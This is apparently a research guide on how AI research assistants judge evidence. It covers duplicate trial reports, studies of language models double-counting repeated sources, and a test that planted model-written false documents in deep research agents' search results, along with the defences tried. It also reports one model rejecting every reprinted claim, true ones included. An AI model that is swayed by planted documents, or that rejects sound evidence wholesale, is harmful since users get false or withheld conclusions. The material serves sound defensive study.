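| 2 | Main report and longer follow-up from trial B | 1 |
| 3 | Reviews that describe trials A and B | 0 |
| 1 | Meta-analysis that pools trials A and B | 0 |
| 1 | Experiment on rats | 0 for this claim about people |
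| 1 | Commentary | 0 |

The dozen papers describe two trials in people. The meta-analysis may still be the best paper to read first, because it combines the trials' numbers and may report errors in them. But it does not count as a third trial, and two meta-analyses of the same trials are not independent of each other. The rat experiment is a separate study and may suggest how the supplement works, but it does not test the claim about people.

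A new study in people also has to test the same claim. Krishna and colleagues describe a claim about using the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance treatment after a patient's first chemotherapy. A positive result in patients whose cancer had returned is independent evidence about the drug, but it does not confirm that claim.

### When the links are unknown

An assistant often cannot tell whether two papers describe the same patients. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume independence until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that researchers in one field are commonly influenced by the same third parties, so independence is a poor default. His reply is convincing for scientific papers, which also often share datasets and methods.

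Assuming complete dependence can be wrong too. Shao and colleagues calculated the error from keeping only the earliest of each source's three reports. When all the reports erred independently, the resulting probability was typically off by about 21 percentage points. Using the majority verdict of each source's reports instead reduced the error to about 14 points. An assistant that counts a study once should therefore read all of that study's reports before deciding what the study found. Engineers use similarly cautious rules when they combine sensor readings with unknown correlations. One such rule, covariance intersection, gives up some information to avoid double counting.

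If trial B has no registration number and its patients may be a subset of those in trial A, the assistant can calculate the claim's probability both for one trial and for two. With the illustrative 65% reliability, the results are 65% and 77.5%. The assistant should treat the opposing studies the same way, because merging doubtful duplicates on only one side would favour the other.

If the advice is the same whether the papers describe one trial or two, the assistant can give the range and move on. Otherwise, it should look for the trial's protocol or ethics approval, or suggest that the user ask the authors whether the patients overlap. Until it has an answer, it can report "one or two trials, described in six papers".

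## Whether language models discount repeated evidence

An assistant that has traced the supplement papers to two trials still has to weigh them as two trials. A language model may count a second report of one trial as a second trial. It may also learn that several reports share a source and then trust them less than it would trust a single report. Experiments published in 2026 found both errors.

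### Recognising a shared trial but counting it twice

Krishna and colleagues tested whether models that can recognise when papers share a trial also account for this when they weigh evidence. They built 14 sets of real clinical papers, each set about one claim. Three of the original sets dealt only with shared trials. They covered erenumab for migraine, dupilumab for asthma, and a class of drugs for kidney disease.

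In the recognition task, a model read the first report and two further papers, and had to pick which of the two came from an independent trial. It did this ten times per set, five times with the papers in each order. The weighing task used a new call, without the recognition task in its context. The model read the first report and only one further paper, then judged the claim and stated whether the evidence included independent confirmation.

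GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all 10 calls for each of the three sets. In the weighing task, however, when a second report of the same trial had its own title, date and results, the model counted it as independent confirmation in all 5 calls for each set. It never made this mistake in the 45 control calls, where the added material was an exact repeat or contained nothing new.

The four smaller models did no better. Qwen3-4B showed the same contrast in two sets and Ministral-3-8B in one. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B picked the independent trial in five of ten calls, the same result a model would get by always choosing the first paper. The researchers could not score many of the smaller models' answers because they were not in the required format.

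In two later sets, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers added study identifiers and an instruction to combine the evidence by underlying trial. GPT-5.5's double counting fell from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5 in each set, and it still counted the independent trial every time. Ministral's double counting fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5 in the lung cancer set, but Qwen and Gemma kept making the error in every call. In the kidney set, a general rule about dependent studies corrected GPT-5.5 even without a label showing which papers shared a trial.

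The main weakness is the small number of sets. Repeating a prompt five times shows that an answer is stable but does not measure how common the error is. If GPT-5.5 made this error in half of all such cases, the chance of it making the error in all five of five randomly chosen cases would be about 3%, but Krishna and colleagues selected their cases for a clear contrast, not at random. Their main measure is also a yes-or-no statement, which does not show how much the second report raised the model's confidence.

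*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap using 500 controlled scenarios. Models could identify a feature that should affect their judgement, such as a source's reliability, without it affecting their answers. Adding an explicit weighting rule to an organised record of the evidence made the answers of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models 39 and 47 percentage points more sensitive to reliability. A 9-billion-parameter model did not respond in the same way.

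### When repetition changes an answer

Repetition can also affect which of two conflicting sources a model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, organisation or event, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally favoured the government's version until the researchers repeated the social media user's.

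| How the social media version appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.9 percentage points |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| In one table that named two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, the models switched to the social media version. They reacted mainly to seeing the table twice, even though a second user should matter more than a second copy. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

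These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the evidence was a pair of bare tables. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used more realistic material. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that opposed each model's initial answer. The passages were either from different documents or AI-written paraphrases of one document.

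| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When models changed their answers, they did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. The paraphrases gained their advantage as more of them accumulated. Extra paraphrases had less effect when the model had already received a passage supporting each side, though only Llama showed this consistently.

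The questions have no agreed answers, so a changed answer was not necessarily wrong, but it is hard to justify changing an answer more often for reworded copies of one document than for several different documents. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference, but Naphade asked only after they had given a first answer, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason beforehand. The models' own explanations are not a safeguard either, since Llama was right for only 26% of the questions when it had to name the document that had influenced it most.

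Repetition matters much less when the sources do not conflict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked four small models for facts about fictional events and supplied documents that all supported the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five identical copies, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different types, such as a news report and a blog post, it answered 87.8% correctly.

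Ross and colleagues' results probably look so different from GroupQA's because the models here had to find a fact rather than choose between competing claims. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found that the effect of repetition depends on the model's existing view. In its experiments, models more readily adopted a source's error if it matched an answer they already found plausible.

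### Copied news stories

News offers many real examples of repetition because newspapers reprint one another's stories. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out many articles that could have matched.

They then tested how many false claims about invented people four models would accept. Each model read one report or several identical copies from different invented outlets. Some runs included a note that the copies were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

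| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The models had no information showing that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The percentages therefore measure how much the models relied on the reports. Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note, but both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain this drop for phi4. Gemini Flash already accepted almost any single report, so copies could have little effect.

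Gemini Pro made the opposite error. Three reprints of one story are worth as much as one report, so the note should have brought its acceptance rate back to about 64%. Instead, the model accepted none of the claims, including the true ones. When the researchers allowed it to answer "Unsure", it gave that more defensible answer for every claim with the note. The note also cut its acceptance of three differently worded reports from 100% to 36%, although nothing in the reports confirmed that they were rewrites. A false note saying the copies were independent had no clear effect on any model.

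Removing copies before the model read them worked better than explaining them to the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used software to keep one report from each group of copies. phi4 then accepted 9% of copied lies, down from about 60%, and Llama accepted 7%, down from a similar level. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

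Software has to recognise copies before it can discount them. Comparing the wording found none of the copies that AI had rewritten. A second method checked how many names, numbers and dates in the later report were missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details. A follow-up to a supplement trial also contains new figures, so this method would probably miss it.

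### When counting once makes answers worse

An instruction to count each source once can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues measured this loss with 2,976 puzzles that have an exact answer. Each puzzle again had two independent sources, each with three reports that were 65% reliable, this time about a hidden value of 0 or 1. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (always all right or all wrong).

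Four models estimated the probability that the value was 1, with and without the instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The table gives the typical distance between their estimates and the exact probability, in percentage points, calculated from the study's mean squared errors.

| Correlation within a source | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, without | Opus and Sol, with | Claude Haiku 5.5, without | Haiku, with |
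|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | almost 0 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | almost 0 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Opus and Sol combined the reports almost perfectly without help. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly and discarded four of the six reports, even when each one added information. Haiku gave repeated reports too much weight. At a correlation of 1, it counted three agreeing reports from one source as 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction corrected most of this error.

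At a correlation of 0, the instruction reduced GPT-6 Luna's typical error from 28 points to 25, even though Luna rarely followed the rule. Luna often repeated the starting probability given in the prompt, and the instruction seems to have made it do so less. At the other three correlation levels, its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Opus and Sol obeyed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate, so a developer can't judge such an instruction by whether the model obeys it.

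Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, in which they told the model that a copy adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may still add something, and that it should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. The note never made any of the four models noticeably worse, but it helped Haiku less than the strict instruction did when the reports were strongly correlated. Listing the reports under source headings, with no instruction, changed little.

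Real papers give no such numbers. When the researchers replaced the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus gave the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the exact answer can't be calculated without the numbers. The puzzles show that these models can combine dependent reports correctly when given the degree of dependence, but not that they can work it out from a set of papers.

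### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models generally make better use of information about shared sources. GPT-5.5 followed the grouping instruction that Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B ignored. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Opus and Sol used the stated correlations far better than Haiku and Luna, though some of the gap may come from reasoning, which was on only for Opus and Sol. Gemini Pro responded to information about shared sources but used it badly, rejecting every reprinted claim.

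There is less evidence that stronger models do better when they have to notice the shared source themselves. GPT-5.5 double-counted in all five sets that dealt only with shared trials. In the experiments on repetition, models with 70 billion parameters or more were still susceptible. But Krishna and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and none of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so newer models may make the error less often.

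### The instruction to give

"Count each source once" can mean two things. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, it meant reading one report and ignoring the rest. In Krishna and colleagues' test, the model read every report but combined them by trial. The second meaning suits research papers better, because it keeps what later reports add. A developer could write:

> Group the papers by the trial, dataset or experiment they come from. Read every paper in a group, and use any new outcomes, longer follow-up or corrections. Count the group as one test of the claim. Do not trust a study less because several papers describe it. If you are unsure whether two papers share a study, say so.

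The warning against trusting a study less is meant to prevent Gemini Pro's error. No experiment has tested this exact wording, and it may not work for small models. For those models, software should first group the papers by study, then give the model one combined summary of each. Software can safely delete exact copies for any model.

The grouping also has to be right. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, ran 104,402 trials with six models and deliberately introduced errors into the groups. Wrongly splitting a group increased the weight of its evidence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate groups reduced it by 9 to 32. The software should therefore flag doubtful links instead of guessing.

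The same instruction helped one model and harmed another, so developers should test their own model with and without it on questions whose answers they know. They should keep the instruction only if it makes the answers more accurate, and repeat the test when they change the model or the rest of the prompt. Testing need not be expensive. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for all 57,600 requests to the four commercial models in their study.

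## Whether language models defer to sources that look authoritative

A single source can also mislead a language model if it looks like research. The best-known case is an eye disease that researchers invented. This case shows how widely a false claim can spread, but controlled experiments are better evidence of what makes models accept one.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly irritated and discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of a screen. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints to see whether chatbots would repeat it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

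The preprints were full of jokes. The title of *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design", and the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The authors thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and stated in at least one of the papers that it was entirely made up. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

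An assistant that read only the abstract would have missed most of this. The abstract of *Bixonimania* resembles an ordinary trial report, with 50 participants and a group exposed to twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. But it gives the light's wavelength as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red rather than blue.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions put to the chatbots mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light, not the disease.

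These answers do not show that the academic format led the chatbots to treat the disease as real. *Bixonimania* appeared on its preprint server on 6 May 2024, after the April answers, so the chatbots must have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint. The team had also invented the word, so a chatbot would have found nothing that contradicted the team's claims.

Repeating the question today would not be a fair test of newer models. Bixonimania has a Wikipedia page, and news articles have exposed the hoax. A model that labels the disease fake may be drawing on this coverage, and could still present a hoax that nobody has exposed as real.

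### From a preprint to a journal

The invented disease also reached the medical literature. In November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. The paper's discussion section describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cites a reference. This description comes just after a claim that long screen time makes dark circles worse, so the invented disease seems to support the study's own finding.

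*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026. The retraction notice gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease, and says the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* eleven days later, almost two years after posting it.

For 16 months, an assistant looking for confirmation of the disease could therefore have found it in a journal. The study's patient data don't cover bixonimania, so the only support for that sentence was the reference, and an assistant that read the reference's full text would have found the jokes.

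### False documents among a research agent's sources

Controlled tests can change one feature of a source at a time. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 100 tasks for deep research agents with a specific false conclusion. A language model wrote documents arguing for these conclusions, and the researchers added them to the agents' search results without publishing them online. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

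Two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were each tested with three models. No report reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. The average was 61.0% with three false documents and 58.3% with five, so additional documents mattered much less than the first. A language model scored the reports and agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

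Zhu and colleagues then varied the kind of institution named as the source and the style of the text. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent. The table shows how many reports adopted the false conclusion when there were three false documents.

| Style and institution of the false documents | DeerFlow and WebThinker, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
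| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

For the open-source agents, style mattered more than the institution. Changing the style from a paper to a social media post lowered adoption by 23.5 percentage points, while changing the institution from high-authority to low-authority lowered it by 14.8. Papers had the highest adoption rate and posts the lowest for every combination of agent and model.

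Blogs misled the agents more often than news articles did, so reputation alone does not explain the order of the styles. Texts written as papers or blogs may contain fuller arguments than those written as news articles or posts. The experiment changed the whole text, so it cannot separate the effect of looking like a paper from the effect of giving more reasons.

The institution mattered more for Gemini, with adoption falling from 54% to 8%. One document misled it in 27% of reports, half the rate with three documents. But the researchers could not add documents to Gemini's web search, so they supplied them through a feature for local files. Gemini may treat such files differently from web pages, for instance as material the user wants it to rely on.

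The researchers made sure that false documents were available, so these percentages are not the share of deep research reports that are wrong. If one task in 50 brought up such a document, an adoption rate of 54.7% would affect about 1% of reports. The test also included no matching documents with true conclusions, so it does not show whether the agents believed false documents more readily than they would have believed accurate ones that nothing else confirmed.

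### When the false document arrives

The timing of the false documents made the largest difference. On average, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were present before the research began, 44.2% when they appeared while the agent was gathering evidence, and 85.5% when they appeared just before it wrote its report.

False documents introduced early misled 27.7% of WebThinker's reports, compared with 53.3% of DeerFlow's. WebThinker breaks a task into smaller questions and condenses what it finds, so later evidence has more chances to displace an early document. When the false documents arrived just before writing, the figures were 87.7% for WebThinker and 83.3% for DeerFlow, so WebThinker was apparently no better at rejecting a false document it had just received.

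The position of the documents in the search results hardly mattered. Adoption was 66.2% when they were at the top and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. Ranking a doubtful source low therefore does little to protect an assistant that still reads it.

### Recognising a false document and still using it

Before the main test, the researchers had five models with web search check each document and kept only those that all five classed as misleading. The five included the three models that powered the open-source agents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which also wrote the documents, still adopted their conclusions in most of its reports.

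| Model | Reports misled in DeerFlow | Reports misled in WebThinker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 50% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 76% | 55% |

Of the three models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest on a general index of ability, but it was the most easily misled in WebThinker. The models' ability to check a document when asked differed from what they did when writing a report. Models that can tell when two papers share a trial, but still count it twice, show the same gap. Developers should therefore make checking a separate task rather than assume that a capable model will do it while writing.

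### Defences that reduce the problem

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence supported it, and to base important claims on primary sources or reliable independent ones. The other was a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and revised the report.

Without a defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. The instruction reduced this to 37–57%, and the second agent to 20–58%. Using both worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, lowering the rate to 15% for one of them. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow still adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports when both were used, slightly more than with either defence alone.

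The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the false documents, so it could find them again and accept them as confirmation. A better check would use a different kind of source, such as a trial registry or a laboratory's publication list. The results also cover only false conclusions. A defence that made the agent reject every unfamiliar claim would score well on this test but discard true findings, as happened when Gemini Pro rejected every reprinted news story.

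### What a bare citation does

A citation can influence a model even without a document behind it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and invented citations. Each citation is little more than an author, a journal or other venue, and a year.

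Researchers tested seven models and had another model judge whether each answer was factually wrong. Both real and invented citations raised every model's average error rate across true and false claims. The increase was often large when an invented citation accompanied a true claim.

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 44% |
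| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 37% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% |

Khurana and colleagues describe these errors as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to citations should make fewer errors on true claims, because the citation appears to support the right answer. Llama, GPT and Claude made fewer errors on false claims when there was an invented citation, by 6.5 percentage points for Claude and almost 14 for Llama. The citation seems to have made these three models more doubtful of both true and false claims.

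Invented citations increased errors on false claims by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4, which is closer to what deference would produce. But these models' errors on true claims also rose, which deference cannot explain. DeepSeek's errors on false claims hardly changed.

Mismatched citations may explain part of the doubt. In this test, a "real" citation refers to an existing publication, whether or not it supports the claim. The general knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the researchers borrowed citations from the other subjects. A true statement about a film could appear beside a medical paper, and doubt is a reasonable response to such a pairing. Errors were most common on general knowledge claims, where Llama's error rate reached 78% when the claim was true and the citation invented.

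The results for law also suggest that a citation's effect depends on whether it matches the subject of the claim. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 36% of those with a citation from another subject. The benchmark is therefore a good reason to test how a model reacts to irrelevant or invented references, but it does not show that an accurate, relevant citation makes answers worse.

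Journal prestige made almost no difference to error rates for invented citations. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and the rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points between tiers, with no steady rise or fall. The region suggested by the author's surname also had little effect. Wording had a larger effect, and in most models, opening a claim with "According to" and the source was among the most error-prone formats.

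The flat error rate does not rule out deference to famous journals. The comparison appears to combine true and false claims, which the benchmark contains in equal numbers. If a famous journal made a model more willing to accept any claim, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Separate results for true and false claims would show whether this happened.

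### Why the two tests disagree about authority

Zhu and colleagues found that authority mattered, while Khurana and colleagues found that prestige did not. Both findings may be right, because the studies compared different kinds of sources. AuthorityBench mostly compares stronger journals with weaker ones. The deep research test covers a wider range, and the low-authority sources in its pilot included a blog and a community forum. A model might be able to tell a research institute from a forum but not a leading journal from an obscure one.

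The two tests also gave models different material to judge. AuthorityBench identified the source in a few words attached to a single claim, which the model could often check against its memory. The deep research test attached the source to a whole document, and the model probably had no memory of the subject, because some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist. A source's name may matter more when a model has little other information for judging a claim.

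The two tests also measured different outcomes. Zhu and colleagues counted only false conclusions, so greater trust in a source always raised their figure, while AuthorityBench counted errors in both directions. The tests had no models in common, and neither covered the strongest models of late 2026. Giving the same models the same documents under different journal names would be more informative than comparing these two tests.

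### Other tests of who and what models believe

Tests with conflicting sources suggest that models respond to broad types of source. Before adding repetition to their conflicting tables, Schuster and colleagues varied only the named source. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one without, and most had a slight preference for people with academic titles.

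The preference varied in size and was sometimes small. In Gemma 3 4B, naming a government agency on one side and a social media user on the other moved the answer only 3.4 percentage points towards the agency, compared with 29.6 points when the other side had no named source. All the sources were invented, so the models could not have had any information about their record.

Medical tests also suggest that language models defer to sources that look authoritative. Omar and colleagues (2026), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, put false medical information into hospital discharge notes, social media posts and invented patient cases. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the 20 models tested accepted errors more often in the discharge notes than in social media conversations. The notes also differ from the posts in vocabulary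 and tone, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the source.

The same study tested deference to authority more directly by varying how the false claim was argued. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most kinds of faulty argument made models less likely to accept a claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. Accounts of the study's size differ. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the lead institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

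Earlier work suggested that language models are little influenced by signs of scholarship. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), researchers collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one passage for each side and recorded which side the answer took. The answer depended most on how closely a passage matched the question. Adding scientific references made no difference or made the passage slightly less persuasive.

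This conflicts with the later results less than it seems to. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates, and did not test whether a passage's publisher mattered. They added references to existing text, whereas Zhu and colleagues had whole documents written as papers. The 2024 study also used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its finding about relevance may still help explain why false documents written for a particular task misled agents so often.

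A model's stated judgments about sources do not reliably predict which sources influence its answers. Wan and colleagues found little connection between the passages that models rated as convincing and the passages that changed the models' answers. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the response contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

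### How much trust an authoritative appearance deserves

Some deference is reasonable, because research institutes are right about their subjects more often than anonymous social media users. Looking authoritative is evidence of accuracy to the extent that accurate documents look that way more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose 80% of accurate documents on a question look like research papers, and 40% of inaccurate ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a claim that started at even odds becomes 67% likely to be true.

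Language models make it easy to write a false document that looks like a paper. If the share of inaccurate documents that look like papers rose to 70%, the ratio would fall to 1.14 and the probability to 53%. A trial registration or a hospital's own record of a study is harder to fake, so it keeps more of its value as evidence.

If an assistant's last search on the blood pressure supplement turns up a new trial from an impressive-sounding institute, it should check the trial before writing. It can look for the institute, the authors' earlier work and the trial's registration, and read the full text for signs like those that exposed bixonimania. If it cannot confirm that the trial took place, it can mention the document as unverified, but it should base its conclusion on the trials it has verified.

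## Combining the checks into a judgement about a claim

An assistant that has checked its sources still has to turn the results into one answer. Suppose a new search on the blood pressure supplement returns twelve papers with 2,400 citations among them, and all twelve conclude that the supplement works. In this made-up example, the papers contain the following:

| Papers | What they contain | Citations | Fall in systolic pressure compared with placebo |
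|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Analyses of one dataset, from trial A (256 people) | 1,700 | 6 mm Hg |
| 3 | Reviews that pool trials A and C | 385 | 8.2 mm Hg |
| 1 | Trial C (144 people), which its journal retracted because the data were fabricated | 300 | 12 mm Hg |
| 1 | Trial B (256 people), a preprint by an unconnected team that repeated trial A | 15 | 3 mm Hg |

Real searches also return many papers based on the same data. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues, who used trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers based on 36 health datasets. Nine of the datasets exceeded the forecast by about 11,577 papers in 2025, roughly half of the papers based on them that year. This excess makes a search more likely to return repeated analyses of one dataset, though it does not show that any particular paper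 is bad.

### A procedure that a user can audit

The assistant can work through seven steps and record the result of each.

| Step | What the assistant does | What it records in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Writes down the people, treatment, comparison and outcome | Adults with high blood pressure; daily supplement for 12 weeks; placebo; systolic pressure |
| 2. Find the primary studies | Searches for trials and follows citations back to papers with their own data | Nine papers with data and three reviews |
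| 3. Remove retracted and invented items | Looks up every paper and reads any notice | All twelve papers exist; trial C removed for fabricated data |
| 4. Group reports by study | Compares registration numbers, datasets and recruitment dates | Seven papers from trial A, one from trial B |
| 5. Choose what to read closely | Uses venue and citation signals to direct attention, not to set weights | Trial B, because nobody has reviewed it; trial A's most cited paper, because the reviews rely on it |
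| 6. Judge the methods | Checks whether the data are believable, then whether the design guards against bias | Unexplained differences between trial A's papers; no concerns about trial B |
| 7. Search for contrary results | Looks for failed replications, criticism and registered trials without results | A third trial, D, ended three years ago and has published nothing |

The four parts of the claim in the first step follow the format that *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) recommends for medical questions. Writing them down before searching stops the assistant from counting a trial of healthy athletes, or one that measured only cholesterol, as support.

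Besides removing trial C's own paper, the assistant should replace the reviews' pooled figure with one calculated from the remaining trials, because trial C's data raised the reviews' estimate from 6 to 8.2 mm Hg. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 847 systematic reviews with retracted trials in their meta-analyses. Leaving those trials out changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%.

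Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent needed to produce them. The record makes this possible. For example, a user who doubts that seven papers share a trial can compare their registration numbers without repeating the search.

### Excluding every flagged source

After the seven steps, the assistant has to decide how much each source counts. The simplest rule is to drop any source that fails a check. A user can easily reproduce the result, and a fabricated trial that the rule catches no longer affects the estimate. Dropping sources can reverse a conclusion. Slides on the National Academies website describe a review suggesting that ivermectin, a drug some doctors tried against Covid-19, could greatly reduce deaths. An integrity assessment excluded 7 of the 18 eligible trials, and the remaining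 11 showed no benefit.

Exclusion works badly when the rule tests for the wrong thing. If the assistant skips the grouping step, drops only the retracted paper and treats every other paper with data as a separate trial, it counts eight trials with an average fall of 5.6 mm Hg (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.7).

If the assistant also drops preprints and papers with fewer than 50 citations, it loses trial B, the only independent test, and keeps seven analyses of the same patients. The estimate rises to 6.0 (4.9 to 7.1) and looks far more precise than it is, since trial A's own interval is 3.1 to 8.9.

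### Adding up a weighted score

A weighted score keeps doubtful sources but gives them less influence. Deng and colleagues propose using signals such as venue reputation, which they argue generally correlate with quality, though they acknowledge exceptions. They also suggest checking whether others have replicated a study, whether its data are available and whether it follows reporting guidelines. A score can use weak evidence that exclusion would discard, and software can calculate it for thousands of papers.

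Suppose the assistant gives a journal article 3 points and a preprint 1, adds 2 points for more than 100 citations, and subtracts 4 for a retraction. Each of trial A's seven papers scores 5, which makes 35 in total. Trial B scores 1. Trial C also scores 1, because 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The weighted average is

(35 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 12) / 37 = 6.1 mm Hg

The fabricated trial has as much influence as the sound replication, because its journal and citations offset most of the penalty. Grouping the papers first does not solve this, because Trial A then has 5 points and the others 1 each, and the estimate rises to 6.4. A developer could increase the penalty, but no evidence shows how many citations should offset a retraction. Citation counts barely predict whether a finding will replicate, so it is hard to justify giving them any weight.

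Weights are useful when they measure something relevant. Meta-analyses usually weight each trial by its precision, which depends largely on the number of participants. Trials A and B are equally precise, so they get equal weight, and the pooled estimate is 4.5 mm Hg (2.4 to 6.6). These weights reflect only chance error, so someone still has to judge whether each trial is believable and well designed.

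### Structured judgement with INSPECT-SR and GRADE

INSPECT-SR is a tool for deciding whether a randomised trial's data and results are believable. Assessments of bias do not establish this, because they are based on the trial's own description of its methods. Wilkinson and colleagues selected the tool's 21 checks through surveys and meetings of experts. The checks cover notices issued after publication, the conduct of the trial, its text and figures, and its results. For example, a reviewer asks whether the team could have recruited the reported number of patients in the stated time, and whether the reported averages are mathematically possible.

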